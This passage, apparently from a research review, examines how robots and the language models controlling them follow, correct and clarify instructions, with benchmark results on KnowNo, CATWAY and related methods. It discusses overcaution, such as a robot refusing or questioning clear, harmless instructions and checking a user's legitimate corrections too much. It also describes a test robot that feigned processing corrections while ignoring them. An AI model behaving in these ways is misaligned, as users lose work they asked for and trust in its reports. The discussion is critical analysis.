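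- **Decision sensitivity:** x⁻ changes the task, so a*(x⁻, s) ≠ a*(x, s). The robot passes if it chooses the correct action for each instruction.

Invariance tests check that a robot does the same thing when an instruction is reworded, and sensitivity tests check that it acts differently when the instruction's meaning changes. A policy that always performs the scene's usual task would pass every invariance test on that task and fail every sensitivity test. A policy whose movements change with every paraphrase would fail the invariance tests.

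Liu and colleagues based their benchmark on 85 situations that they recorded and verified with a real robot, but no robot moved during the test. Four text-only language models chose from the actions available in each situation. All four were better at preserving a decision (invariance) than at updating it after a change in the instruction (sensitivity). The strongest, GLM-5, scored 96.1% on invariance and 84.3% on sensitivity, and the weakest, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 65.7% and 47.1%. Since these models received no images, a vision shortcut cannot explain the gap. Updating a decision seems to be harder than preserving it even when the choice is purely verbal.

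Combining requirements caused further errors. Some tasks combined an instruction to inspect everything except one object with an instruction not to inspect a second one. Qwen2.5-7B got only 5% of these right. Even GLM-5 failed 18.2% of the combined tasks whose parts it had all solved separately.

### Amplifying the effect of the words

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual action guidance. The software computes each movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

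guided action = action without words + ω × (action with words − action without words)

If ω is 1, the result is the policy's ordinary action. Suppose a robot has nearly always fetched a cup on the left, and the user now asks for a bowl on the right. The arm's next movement would be 4 cm to the left without the instruction and 1 cm to the left with it. This 3 cm shift to the right is too small to change the arm's direction. Setting ω to 1.5, the value the team used for π0 and π0.5, increases the shift to 4.5 cm, so the arm moves 0.5 cm to the right.

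The simplest version runs the same model without the instruction to find the action it would take without words. On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's completion of new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%. A separate model trained only on images gives a cleaner estimate of the action based on the scene alone. With it, completion rose to 21.7%, but π0.5 still carried out the old task more often than the new one, in 36.2% of runs instead of 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with ω set to 3. On the real arm, guidance with the separate model raised π0.5's average success by 17.2 percentage points.

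The second calculation increased the time for each block of 15 movement steps from 80 milliseconds to about 130. The separate model nearly doubled the memory required, from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes. If ω is too high, the movements become less accurate. Guidance also cannot enable the robot to perform a skill the policy has never learned.

Better training data may help more than guidance. For four of the real-robot tasks, the team varied the number of training demonstrations of the less familiar request. With none, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 runs without guidance and 8 with it. With two demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 22 runs without guidance and 30 with it. This fits the inequality above, because even a few examples of a second task in the same scene make the words informative.

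Counterfactual action guidance is also a doubtful remedy for the instruction shortcut. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing the whole instruction removes both its direct influence on the action and its influence through the image, so exaggerating the difference can also strengthen the robot's tendency to move towards a memorised location. Their alternative amplifies the influence through the image and suppresses the direct one. On LIBERO tasks with relocated objects, it raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

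Lian and colleagues instead change how the network is trained. Their method rewards the network when its internal representation of the action makes the instruction easier to predict than the scene alone does. This raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5% and adds no computation when the robot is running.

### High scores and newer models

*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers that is not yet peer-reviewed, reports that success rate is the only main measure in 57.9% of them and that several recent models average over 98% on the LIBERO benchmark. But π0.5 scores 96.9% on LIBERO's own tasks and 13.2% on new requests in the same layouts, so a high score is weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. A harder benchmark may not solve this. Strong recent models score only about 40% to 55% on RoboCasa, according to the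 survey, yet hiding the instructions lowered the score of Lian and colleagues' model by just three points on their RoboCasa tasks.

Developers have begun to test instruction-following more directly. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested a successor to π0.5 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The rooms were messy and offered many possible tasks, and each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions. π0.7 followed a significantly larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did. It was also better at indirect descriptions, such as an object for eating soup or the fruit on the largest plate. Success in an unfamiliar kitchen is good evidence against the instruction shortcut, because remembered locations are little help there.

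In two other tests, the robot had to do the opposite of what it had done in its training data. In that data, it put rubbish in the bin and dirty dishes in a tub. The first test reversed this for 12 objects, so a policy that followed its usual routine would have scored zero. In the second, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the team had collected data only for the opposite direction. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors on both tests, but for the microwave task it depended on a second model that turned the instruction into pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, which gave the policy a visual goal as well as the words.

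These results suggest that weak instruction-following is not inherent in VLA models. But the results come from the model's developer, and none of the counterfactual studies described above included π0.7. It is also hard to tell what is new to a model trained on so much data. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes how staff looked for the source of the model's ability to use an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. After a long search, they found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related recordings in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues put success at 60% to 80% for unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar tasks.

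### Consequences for verbal corrections

When a user corrects a VLA model with a new instruction, the correction enters the network in the same way as the original request. A policy that fetches the cup whatever the user asks for will therefore still fetch it after "no, the bowl", even if the user repeats the correction or the camera supplies new images that still show the cup. If the policy has instead learned an instruction shortcut, the correction changes the movement, but possibly in the wrong direction. For example, if the policy has learned to reach down at the word "red", the arm may move away from a red cup on the top shelf when the user says "the red one". Ai and colleagues report that earlier models did very poorly when a person talked them through an unfamiliar task, because they could not follow the individual commands well enough.

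Decision sensitivity is therefore worth measuring before anyone relies on spoken corrections. Another option is to use separate software to bypass the policy's own handling of language, as Kwon and colleagues did. This can work even if the policy barely responds to words, but the software has to interpret the correction properly.

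## Can a robot correct a misreading in the middle of a task?

A robot can notice a mistake during a task only if it has an expectation to compare with what happens. Suppose a user asks for the milk and the robot reaches into the fridge. Its software can predict that the hand will move 8 cm to the left and that the gripper will close on a milk carton. The cameras and joint sensors then show what happened. If the hand moved 10 cm, the robot can correct the movement and try again. If a jar is in the way, the robot needs a new plan for the same goal. If the hand moves as planned but lifts out the cream cheese, the robot has to reconsider what the user asked for.

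The right correction depends on the type of error. Trying again can make up for a slipped grasp, but a robot that misheard "milk" and fetched cream cheese will fetch cream cheese again.

*Inner Monologue* (2022) was an early demonstration of this loop. According to *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026), the system fed reports of success, descriptions of the scene and comments from people back into a language model's planning. *CIRRA* adds that most planners of this kind take the user's goal as fixed and revise only how to reach it, which does not cover the cream cheese case.

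### Was the movement wrong, or the reading?

In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced both kinds of error on simulated LIBERO tasks. Their main policy, Fast-WAM, is a world action model. One module, taken from a video generator, represents how the scene is likely to develop, and a smaller module turns this into movements. A general-purpose model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, checks the robot after each of the first three blocks of movement and then after every fourth block. Each time, it receives the user's request, recent camera images, and a table comparing the hand's commanded and actual motion.

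To cause execution errors, the team added a fixed offset, or drift, to every motion command. In one run, the policy commanded a movement of 5.7 cm to the left and the hand moved 7.8 cm. The previous block had an error in the same direction, so the watching model inferred that something was biasing every command. A misread request does not show up in the table of commanded and actual movements, because the hand still goes where the policy sends it. The watching model has to detect from the images that the robot is reaching for the wrong object. One text-only model, which received the table but no images, raised success under a constant drift from 9% to 78%, but it could not have detected that the robot was reaching for the wrong carton.

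The interpretation errors came from paraphrases, such as "The stove needs to be on now" for "turn on the stove". The table gives the success rates, in per cent, on reworded requests.

| | No drift | Constant drift | Random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 51 | 1 | 14 |
| With feedback about the motion | 57 | 56 | 49 |
| With feedback and a rewritten request | 73 | 81 | 72 |

Rewording the requests made the policy fail about half its runs even when the arm worked perfectly. Feedback about the motion recovered most of the success lost to drift, but without drift it raised success only from 51% to 57%. Correcting for a hand that pulls to the left does not help a robot that has misunderstood the request. When the watching model also rewrote indirect requests as plain commands, success rose in all three conditions, though more than a quarter of the runs without drift still failed. Each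 figure comes from 90 runs, so the higher score under constant drift than under no drift may well be due to chance.

### Does the policy follow the feedback or only react to it?

The simplest way to pass on feedback such as "push right, slightly" is to add it to the instruction. With Fast-WAM, this reduced success on ordinary requests from 42% to 16% under a random drift and from 9% to zero under a constant drift.

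To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave the policy a description of a drift before its first movement, then the opposite description, and measured how its plan changed each time. The plan shifted in the same direction both times, so the policy was reacting to the presence of extra text, not its content. Even a 38-word note with no content lowered the success rate from 96% to 51% when there was no drift.

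The team then trained the movement module to use feedback, with a version of DAgger in which the watching model replaces the expert. The robot carries out the policy's plan minus the estimated drift, and this corrected plan becomes the training target. With the feedback in a separate, marked part of the input, success reached 47% under a constant drift and 56% under a random one. Adding examples that paired the same situation with different feedback, and therefore with different correct movements, raised success to 82% and 80%. In these examples the images alone no longer determined the correct movement, so the policy had to use the words, as Lian and colleagues' inequality would suggest.

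In the final system, success rates reached 87% and 84%. Feedback now changed the policy's plans in nearly the direction it described, and opposite feedback reversed the change. The cosine between the described direction and the actual change was 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

This kind of fault could also be corrected without words. Subtracting the watching model's numerical estimate directly from the commands gave success rates of 84% and 93%, though an engineer has to know the form of the fault in advance. When there was no drift, the feedback lowered success from 96% to 89%, or by about three runs in 45, because the watching model sometimes detected drift that wasn't there.

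Trying again without help achieved very little. In a separate test, the policy first acted alone and then had a second attempt from the same starting position. Under a constant drift, it succeeded within two attempts in 7% of cases without the watching model, and in 84% when it could call on that model after the first failure.

### Going back before starting again

A correct instruction may come too late for a robot to switch tasks. Zhang and colleagues started the robot on a different task from the same scene, then gave it the right instruction after three blocks of movement. The Fast-WAM policy then completed the right task in only 7% of runs, and Cosmos Policy did so in 20%.

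Both policies could follow the same instructions once the robot had reversed its earlier movements, so the wording was not the obstacle. The robot plays back its own commands in reverse order and with the opposite sign, keeping the gripper open, until it returns to a position familiar from training. This step, which the team calls "undo before redo", raised the success rate to 91% for Fast-WAM and 100% for Cosmos Policy. The obstacle was probably distribution shift, since demonstrations of a task rarely begin with the arm halfway through a different one.

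Corrections that changed only the object, such as "the milk, not the butter", seemed easier. The two policies fetched the right grocery in 71% and 47% of runs without undoing, and in every run with it. The figures without undoing are probably too high, because the user always wanted the object that the scene's usual task calls for. A policy that ignored its instruction could therefore fetch the right object by accident. In a related test, the robot received the name of the wrong object and no correction, and Fast-WAM still fetched the one the user wanted in 53% of runs. This could not happen in the test with whole tasks, because ten tasks share one scene, so the 7% from that test is more informative.

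The robot also should not undo good progress when the watching model has only put the user's request into plainer words. Undoing after every rewrite reduced success on reworded requests under constant drift from 81% to 59%. Waiting until the watching model reported that the robot was off task was too late for misheard requests, and Fast-WAM completed 56% of them instead of 96%. The rule that worked was to undo if the robot was doing the wrong task or if its instruction had differed from what the user asked for, but not after a simple rewording. The watching model therefore has to keep a decision when only the wording changes and revise it when the meaning changes, which are the two abilities that Liu and colleagues measured.

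All these experiments took place in simulation. A real robot cannot undo pouring milk by reversing its commands, and opening the gripper drops whatever it holds. Each check also stops the robot for about eight seconds, which is tolerable when it is sorting groceries but not when it is holding a pan under a running tap.

### Coaching a robot in words

Going back helps only if the policy can perform the corrected task. If it can't, a person can break the task into steps it can perform. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to take a short description of the next step, such as "open the fridge door", alongside the overall task. A person can supply this description and change it while the robot works.

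When the developers told π0.7 only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed part of the task. Ai and colleagues report that it did much better with step-by-step instructions. The developers then used these instructions to train a second policy that issues the steps itself, so that the robot could do the task without a coach.

The wording of an instruction may greatly affect whether a robot succeeds. Lucy Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, recalled in an article carried by BusinessGhana that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining its explanation of the task. This is an anecdote, and the article gives neither the number of trials nor the two explanations. If the figures are roughly right, a robot that seems to lack a skill sometimes has it but needs better instructions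 to use it.

Few users would spend half an hour rewording a request. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, automated the search while leaving the VLA model, π0.5, unchanged:

1. A vision-language model watches videos of the robot and describes what it is doing at each moment. A smaller model learns to produce such descriptions from the camera image and the task.
2. A language model rewrites each sequence of descriptions in 16 ways, and the robot tries them out.
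3. The software scores each version by its success rate minus the success rate with the original instruction.
4. The smaller model trains on the best versions. During a task, it chooses new words each time π0.5 is about to compute a block of movements.

In the settings used for training, the complete system improved on π0.5's performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real arm. The trial runs were essential to the system. In simulation, a model trained without them, only on the descriptions from the first step, helped in its training environment, but elsewhere the policy did worse with its wording than with the original instruction. Evidently, the policy can't always use an accurate description of the next step. Rewording the request throughout the task also led the robot to recover from mistakes in ways that rewording it once did not.

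Rewording can also do harm, so Jeong and colleagues added a predictor that estimates from the first image whether rewording will help. The system rewords the request only if this estimate is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they tested the predictor on a set of unfamiliar cases and used those in which rewording had made things worse. If there were 20 such cases and the developers accepted a 10% risk, they would set the threshold so that only two of the 20 estimates exceeded it. The system should then reword at most about 10% of the requests that rewording would harm.

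This guarantee holds only if the requests and scenes the robot encounters in use resemble the test cases, which is hard to ensure in users' homes. The fallback is the user's original wording, so if the policy misreads that wording, the safeguard prevents a further loss but does not correct the misreading.

### Corrections during physical assistance

When a robot is touching someone, a correction is often about how the robot moves. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of spoken corrections with 18 people aged 74 to 90. A mobile robot scratched each participant's forearm, fed them applesauce and wiped their arm with a dry cloth. When a participant spoke, the robot paused while a language model converted the words into changes in position, speed or force. By default, "go slower" halved the speed, and no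 single request could change a setting by more than a factor of three. On average, the robot resumed 1.7 seconds after the participant finished speaking.

The robot also replied aloud, either to confirm the change or, for 17% of utterances, to ask what the person meant. Participants compared this version with one that made the same changes silently. They found the talking robot more transparent and were more confident that it had understood them, but they did not rate their control over the robot or their success at the task significantly higher. The study does not show that the replies made the corrections more accurate.

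A third version ignored all corrections. It paused as if processing the request, then carried on as before. Participants noticed this when the robot was scratching the wrong place. When it was wiping their arm and they asked for a different pressure, most still rated the task a success, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those for the working system. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a perceptual bias in which people who expect a change they can barely feel tend to believe it happened.

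When a correction concerns force, the user's silence afterward is therefore weaker evidence that the correction worked than it was in the two-cup example, where the user could see which cup the robot was reaching for. A person may stop complaining about the pressure because they believe it has changed, even if it hasn't. The robot would do better to compare its own force measurements from before and after the correction.

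### New requests while the robot is busy

A user may also speak up to add a request without withdrawing the first, such as asking for a glass of water while the robot is clearing the table. CIRRA, the system that Zhang, Nan and colleagues built for such cases, can insert the new task into the current plan, put it at the end of the queue, interrupt the current task, or ask for missing details. For ordinary requests, it keeps the existing steps in order and looks for a point when the robot will already be in the right place for the new task.

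Every action also has a label for when the robot may interrupt it. The robot can stop walking across the room at any time, but it may have to bring some movements to a safe point first, and it must finish others. An interruption at the wrong moment could make it drop what it is holding.

The team tested CIRRA on 120 written household situations. Many came in pairs where the requests were almost identical but the robot was at a different stage of its work, so a system that considered only the words would get one of each pair wrong. CIRRA chose the right response in 74.2% of cases, compared with 44.2% for the best system that revises the whole plan. Of its 31 errors, 28 began when the language model mistranslated the request into robot actions. With perfect translations, CIRRA made no errors.

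In 125 trials with a humanoid robot, CIRRA always interrupted at the correct moment, while the other systems did so in at most 51.6% of trials. The comparison somewhat favours CIRRA, because the right answers follow the same rules that its designers built into it. The other systems also did not take the labels into account. The team excluded trials in which the robot failed to grasp an object, so the results provide little evidence about execution errors.

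A system that inserts new steps but keeps every existing one is better suited to additional requests than to corrections. If the user says "the milk, not the butter", the robot has to drop the butter from its plan, but with such a system it would bring both.

### When the user is wrong

In all these experiments, the person giving the correction was right. But people forget where they put things or name the wrong cupboard. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, designed a method that treats a user's factual claim as a hypothesis. The robot first compares the claim with what it has already observed. If its observations confirm the claim, it accepts it, and if they contradict the claim, it rejects it. Otherwise it calculates the expected cost of deciding without further evidence, where p is the probability that the claim is true:

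risk of accepting = (1 − p) × cost of accepting a false claim

risk of rejecting = p × cost of rejecting a true claim

The robot can also ask the user or go and look, and each option carries its own penalty. If looking is sure to settle the question, the robot looks whenever that carries a smaller penalty than any other option.

In one example, the robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the user says the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way, so p is 0.5. Either mistake would carry a penalty of 1, so accepting and rejecting the claim both have a risk of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the robot goes to the cabinet. The door is closed, which is not evidence about the contents, so the robot opens it. It sees only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

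Cheng and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, using pairs of claims about where an object was, one true and one false. Accepting every claim was therefore right half the time. The method was right every time, but so was a rule of always checking the location, because the simulation lists everything in an open cabinet. This result mainly confirms that the robot can tell whether such claims are true when its perception is perfect.

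The robot can skip some checks by estimating how likely a claim is to be true. When it treated every unverified claim as equally likely to be true or false, it decided to look in 306 of 340 cases. The team then let it estimate that probability from where objects usually were in the training data. With these estimates, it used about half an action less per case and made four factual errors in the 340 cases. Each question to the user counted as 0.75, 1.75 or 3 actions, depending on the case. In a second set of 308 cases, the reduction was similar, and the robot again made four errors. A robot that relied on the same estimates without looking or asking made 32 errors.

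These were text simulations without human participants, and every method eventually completed every task. A false claim therefore caused at most a detour, whereas in a real kitchen it could send the robot to the wrong bottle of pills. The comparison with a robot that could ask the user but could not look for itself was inconclusive.

A robot that checks too much is stubborn, which is the opposite fault from what researchers call sycophancy, or uncritical agreement with a user. If someone tells a robot where the salt is and it opens two cabinets to make sure, they may reasonably conclude that it isn't listening. The cost formula includes actions and questions, but not the user's irritation.

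Estimating p from other homes can also make the robot too quick to reject corrections, though this is harder to notice. Suppose a user keeps the salt in the bathroom for gargling. The robot might set p at 0.05, which makes the risk of rejecting the user's claim 0.05. Because that is less than the 0.10 penalty for looking, the robot would reject the claim without checking. Yet corrections are most useful when the user knows something about their home that the robot would not expect.

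The method also suits only claims that the robot can check. The robot can test "The saltshaker is in cabinet 2" by looking in the cabinet, but "I want the blue cup" expresses a wish, which nothing in the kitchen could refute. If the robot looked for evidence before complying with that wish, it would be resisting a legitimate correction.

"Stop, the pan is hot" contains both a claim and a request. The robot may doubt the claim, but stopping for a moment loses little if the user is wrong. If that loss is 0.1 and p is 0.5, the risk of accepting is 0.05, again less than the loss from looking, so the robot should stop first and check the pan afterwards.

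## When should a robot ask before it acts?

A robot can find the saltshaker by opening a cabinet, but only the user knows which cup they want, so the obvious solution is to ask. But each question takes up the user's time, and asking cannot clear up every kind of unclear request.

*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three problems that robotics papers often confuse. A request is ambiguous if it has two or more definite readings, as "pick up the apple on the table" does when there are several apples. It is vague if one of its terms has no sharp boundary, as in "clean this table thoroughly," which doesn't specify when the table is clean enough. Uncertainty is missing knowledge. For example, a user may ask for the toy car under the table when the robot can't see whether it is there.

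Questions work best when a request is ambiguous, because the user can point out the right apple. The robot can look for the toy car by moving around instead of asking. Vague requests are harder to clarify with a question, since few people could define "thoroughly" in advance. It may be easier for the robot to wipe the table once and let the user say whether to continue, as participants in Wang and colleagues' study adjusted the robot's pressure while it wiped their arms.

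### The cost of asking and the cost of a mistake

The cost comparison that Cheng and colleagues used for doubtful claims also works for doubtful requests. If the robot's best reading has a probability p of being right and the user's answer would settle the matter, the robot should ask if

(1 − p) × cost of acting on a wrong reading > cost of asking

For example, a robot might be 80% sure that its user wants the red cup. Bringing the wrong cup would make the user wait an extra 30 seconds, and answering a question would take the user 10 seconds. The expected delay from acting without asking is 0.2 × 30 = 6 seconds, which is less than 10, so the robot should fetch the red cup without asking. It should ask only if its confidence is below about 67%.

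If the user wants the robot to shred a pile of old letters, and the robot is again 80% sure which pile the user means, replacing documents shredded by mistake would take five hours, or 18,000 seconds, if it were possible at all. The expected time lost by acting without asking is therefore 3,600 seconds. Even at 99.9% confidence it would be 18 seconds, so the robot should still ask.

The rule depends on a good estimate of p, but language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called KnowNo that works even if the model's confidence is inaccurate.

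### How KnowNo decides

KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a list of options containing the right one with a chosen probability:

1. For each of n calibration tasks, a language model proposes several next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then rates the options, with ratings that add up to 1.
2. A person marks the correct option. Its score is 1 minus its rating, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer a low rating.
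3. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − error target), rounded up.
4. In a new task, the robot keeps every option with a rating of at least 1 minus that score.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

With 99 calibration tasks and an error target of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option the model rates at 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 or higher. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model rates the plastic bowl at 0.55, the metal bowl at 0.31, a nearby plate at 0.09 and "an option not listed here" at 0.05. Both bowls are rated above 0.28, so the robot asks which one the user means.

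The method works if the new task comes from the same source as the 99 calibration tasks, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the correct option has a rating of at least 0.28 and stays on the list.

This argument holds even if the ratings are inaccurate, but poor ratings lead to more questions. Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E. The planner still chose correctly in 87% of cases, above the target of 85%, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

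If each step of a five-step task had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole task would be right only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore sets its threshold for the whole task, scoring each calibration task by the lowest rating the model gave to any of its correct steps.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over tasks like those in the calibration set, so the robot could be right 97.5% of the time on the easiest four-fifths of requests and only 60% of the time on the rest. The guarantee also counts all mistakes equally, whether the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave or fetches the wrong cup. In its simplest form, the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too lenient. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and a stricter threshold, which gave them a 99% chance of having a set that meets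 the target.

The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. For example, if developers calibrate a robot in an office kitchen and a family uses it in a nursery, the scores from the kitchen may be a poor guide to those in the nursery. The family could recalibrate the robot, but labelling the tasks took Ren and colleagues between 1.5 and 4 hours.

The guarantee would also fail if the correct option were missing from the list. KnowNo includes "an option not listed here" for this case, like the "something else" candidate in the example of the two cups. If that option scores above the threshold, the user can tell the robot what to do instead. In the microwave example it fell below the threshold, so a user who wanted a bowl from the cupboard would have to choose between two wrong answers or stop the robot. If only the plastic bowl had remained, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.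 The extra option keeps such mistakes within the error target only if they are no more common than they were during calibration.

Sun and colleagues also criticise KnowNo for overlooking vagueness. KnowNo handled requests such as "put some blocks in the green bowl", but Ren and colleagues had decided that "some" meant either two or three. This made a vague word ambiguous by giving it two exact meanings, which would be hard to do with "thoroughly".

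In a test with a real arm, the robot sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which it knew. The robot completed 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, while a robot that never asked completed 38%. It asked for help in 92% of trials, which is a lot, but the team had deliberately left out information that the robot needed.

A mobile robot in an office kitchen chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed 76% of the tasks. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the plan, so it does not cover execution errors.

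### Acting, asking or refusing

Some requests call for neither action nor a question. The object may not exist, or the action may be dangerous. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, presents a method that can also refuse, and that assigns a separate cost to each kind of mistake:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

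Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 because a user who insists may get the robot to carry it out.

For each action, the software multiplies the cost under each condition by the probability of that condition and adds the results. It then chooses the action with the lowest total. If an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe, the expected cost is 2.0 for executing, 1.1 for asking and 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks. If the instruction instead had a 10% chance of being infeasible, the expected cost of executing would be only 0.3, and the robot would execute it.

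A language model classifies the instruction ten times and separately rates its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions combines these results to estimate the probabilities. The ten classifications alone are a crude measure of confidence, because they were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the language model. Adding the ratings reduced the average error in the probabilities from 0.189 to 0.165, as measured by the Brier score, which ranges from 0 to 2.

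Derner then tested CATWAY without further adjustment on 441 other household instructions and on 181 instructions for two new settings, an assembly arm and an indoor delivery robot. A third test used 198 instructions from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation benchmark that other researchers built. The table shows the average cost per instruction for three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step.

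| Method | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that includes the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Direct prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY did significantly better than both prompts on household instructions with every model, but the prompts had no labelled examples. The conformal rule, which Derner adapted from KnowNo, used the same household data as CATWAY. Outside the household, CATWAY did not differ significantly from the conformal rule, and its advantage over the prompt that included the costs was significant for only two of the six model set-ups.

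CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six set-ups. Over 852 decisions, the direct prompt executed only one unsafe instruction and the prompt with the costs executed four, so these differences could be due to chance. CATWAY was also more cautious with harmless instructions. It carried out 72% of the clear household instructions and asked about 29% of all household instructions, compared with 92% and 23% for the direct prompt.

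All of these decisions were about text. No robot moved, and a script supplied the users' replies. Derner also set the penalties himself, so a low score means that the decisions matched his priorities, which may differ from those of a robot's users.

### Looking again before asking

When a robot is uncertain because it can't see something, it may be able to find the answer without asking the user. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, put a camera on a robot arm. After each image, a vision-language model decides whether to look from another angle, ask the user or select an object. They compared this with three methods that kept the camera still, and ran each method once in each of nine tabletop scenes.

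| Method | Correct object (out of 9) | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Look again, and ask if necessary | 9 | 3 |
| Ask about one object at a time | 7 | 9 |
| Ask the user to choose between objects | 7 | 8 |
| Select an object immediately | 2 | 0 |

In five scenes, the robot could find the answer by moving its camera, for example to read a letter on top of a box. Both methods that asked questions also found the right object in all five, so looking again reduced the number of questions but did not improve accuracy. In one of these scenes, the robot needed 16 extra views to identify the first volume of a book, and a short question might well have been quicker. Looking takes the robot time but saves the user from having to answer a question, so the better choice depends on how long the user is willing to wait.

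In two other scenes, the user had to choose between boxes of medicine. The robot still had to ask, but the extra views let it read the labels and refer to a medicine by name. With a fixed camera, it asked about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern", which is a risky way to identify a medicine.

In the last two scenes, the requested medicine was out of view, and only the robot that moved its camera found it. Each method had only one trial per scene, so the results show that moving the camera can work, but not how reliably.

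### What questions cost people

Ren and colleagues count questions, as do Liu and Yang, and Derner assigns a penalty of 1 to each unnecessary question about a clear instruction. None of them measured the burden on the people who answer. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study in which people taught a household robot about their belongings while tidying, measured parts of this burden with separate questionnaire items on the effort of working out what the robot still needed to know, the difficulty of recalling details and the disruption of being interrupted. It also asked participants how they experienced questions during tidying and afterwards.

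*ProCompNav* (2026) also studied timing, asking people to choose between a long wait followed by several questions in a row and a short wait followed by questions at regular intervals. A fixed penalty per question ignores such differences. A user may not mind a question while drinking tea but would mind it while carrying a hot pan. If the penalty for asking doubled in CATWAY, the robot would act on a possibly ambiguous instruction when it was 71% sure the instruction was clear, instead of 83%. A robot that could tell when its user was busy could lower its threshold in this way.

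There is little direct evidence on how a robot's questions affect trust. The talking robot in Wang and colleagues' study gave participants more confidence that it had understood them, but it mostly confirmed changes and seldom asked anything, so its questions may not have been the reason. Derner cites a 2026 user study by Horter and colleagues in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. If that preference is widespread, refusing a clear instruction may deserve a higher penalty than the 4 in Derner's table.

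### Confident misreadings

A robot that confidently misreads an instruction has no reason to ask about it. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested vision-language models on 6,069 instructions that they should not have carried out as given. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on only 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model for planning robot actions, on 16.5%. Changes to the prompt raised the robotics model's rate to as much as 93.6%. However, a model that never acted would score 100%, so judging the prompt also requires knowing how often it stops the model from carrying out clear instructions.

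A robot can also make a confident mistake when it misidentifies an object. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly. In the food-sorting test, the object detector often had trouble telling dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty apart, so the team avoided putting them in the same scene. In an ordinary kitchen, such a mix-up would give the language model the wrong name for the object, and the robot might act without asking.

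A correct answer to the robot's question will not help if the planner passes it to a VLA model that performs the usual task for that scene regardless of the instruction.

### Wrong answers

KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly, but they may not, particularly if the question is misleading. In one of Liu and Yang's scenes, the requested medicine was out of view. A robot with a fixed camera asked whether the user meant a black object, which it also described as a white medicine box. The user said yes, and the robot chose the wrong medicine. Another robot offered two wrong objects, and the user picked one. The robot that could move its camera also asked about the wrong boxes at first, but it added that it could not see the requested medicine. The user repeated the name, and the robot kept looking.

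Trained staff make mistakes too, and a driverless car has received a wrong answer from its remote assistance team, so a robot should treat an answer as strong evidence rather than as certain. Suppose the robot with the letters is 96% sure that it should shred pile A, and that 5% of answers are wrong because of mishearing or confusion. It asks, and the answer is pile B. Bayes' rule gives 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048 for pile A and 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038 for pile B, so pile A is still slightly more likely, at 56%. The robot should not shred either pile yet. It could ask again while pointing at pile B, since repeating the question in the same way might produce the same misunderstanding.

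## Does learning from deployment make robots more reliable?

A verbal correction or an answer to a robot's question can help it complete its current task, but the policy's parameters stay the same, so the robot may need the same help again. To make the improvement last, developers have to retrain the policy on data from its deployment. Two studies with real robots report large gains from doing this, one on tasks involving laundry, coffee and cardboard boxes, and the other with a fleet of up to 96 robots.

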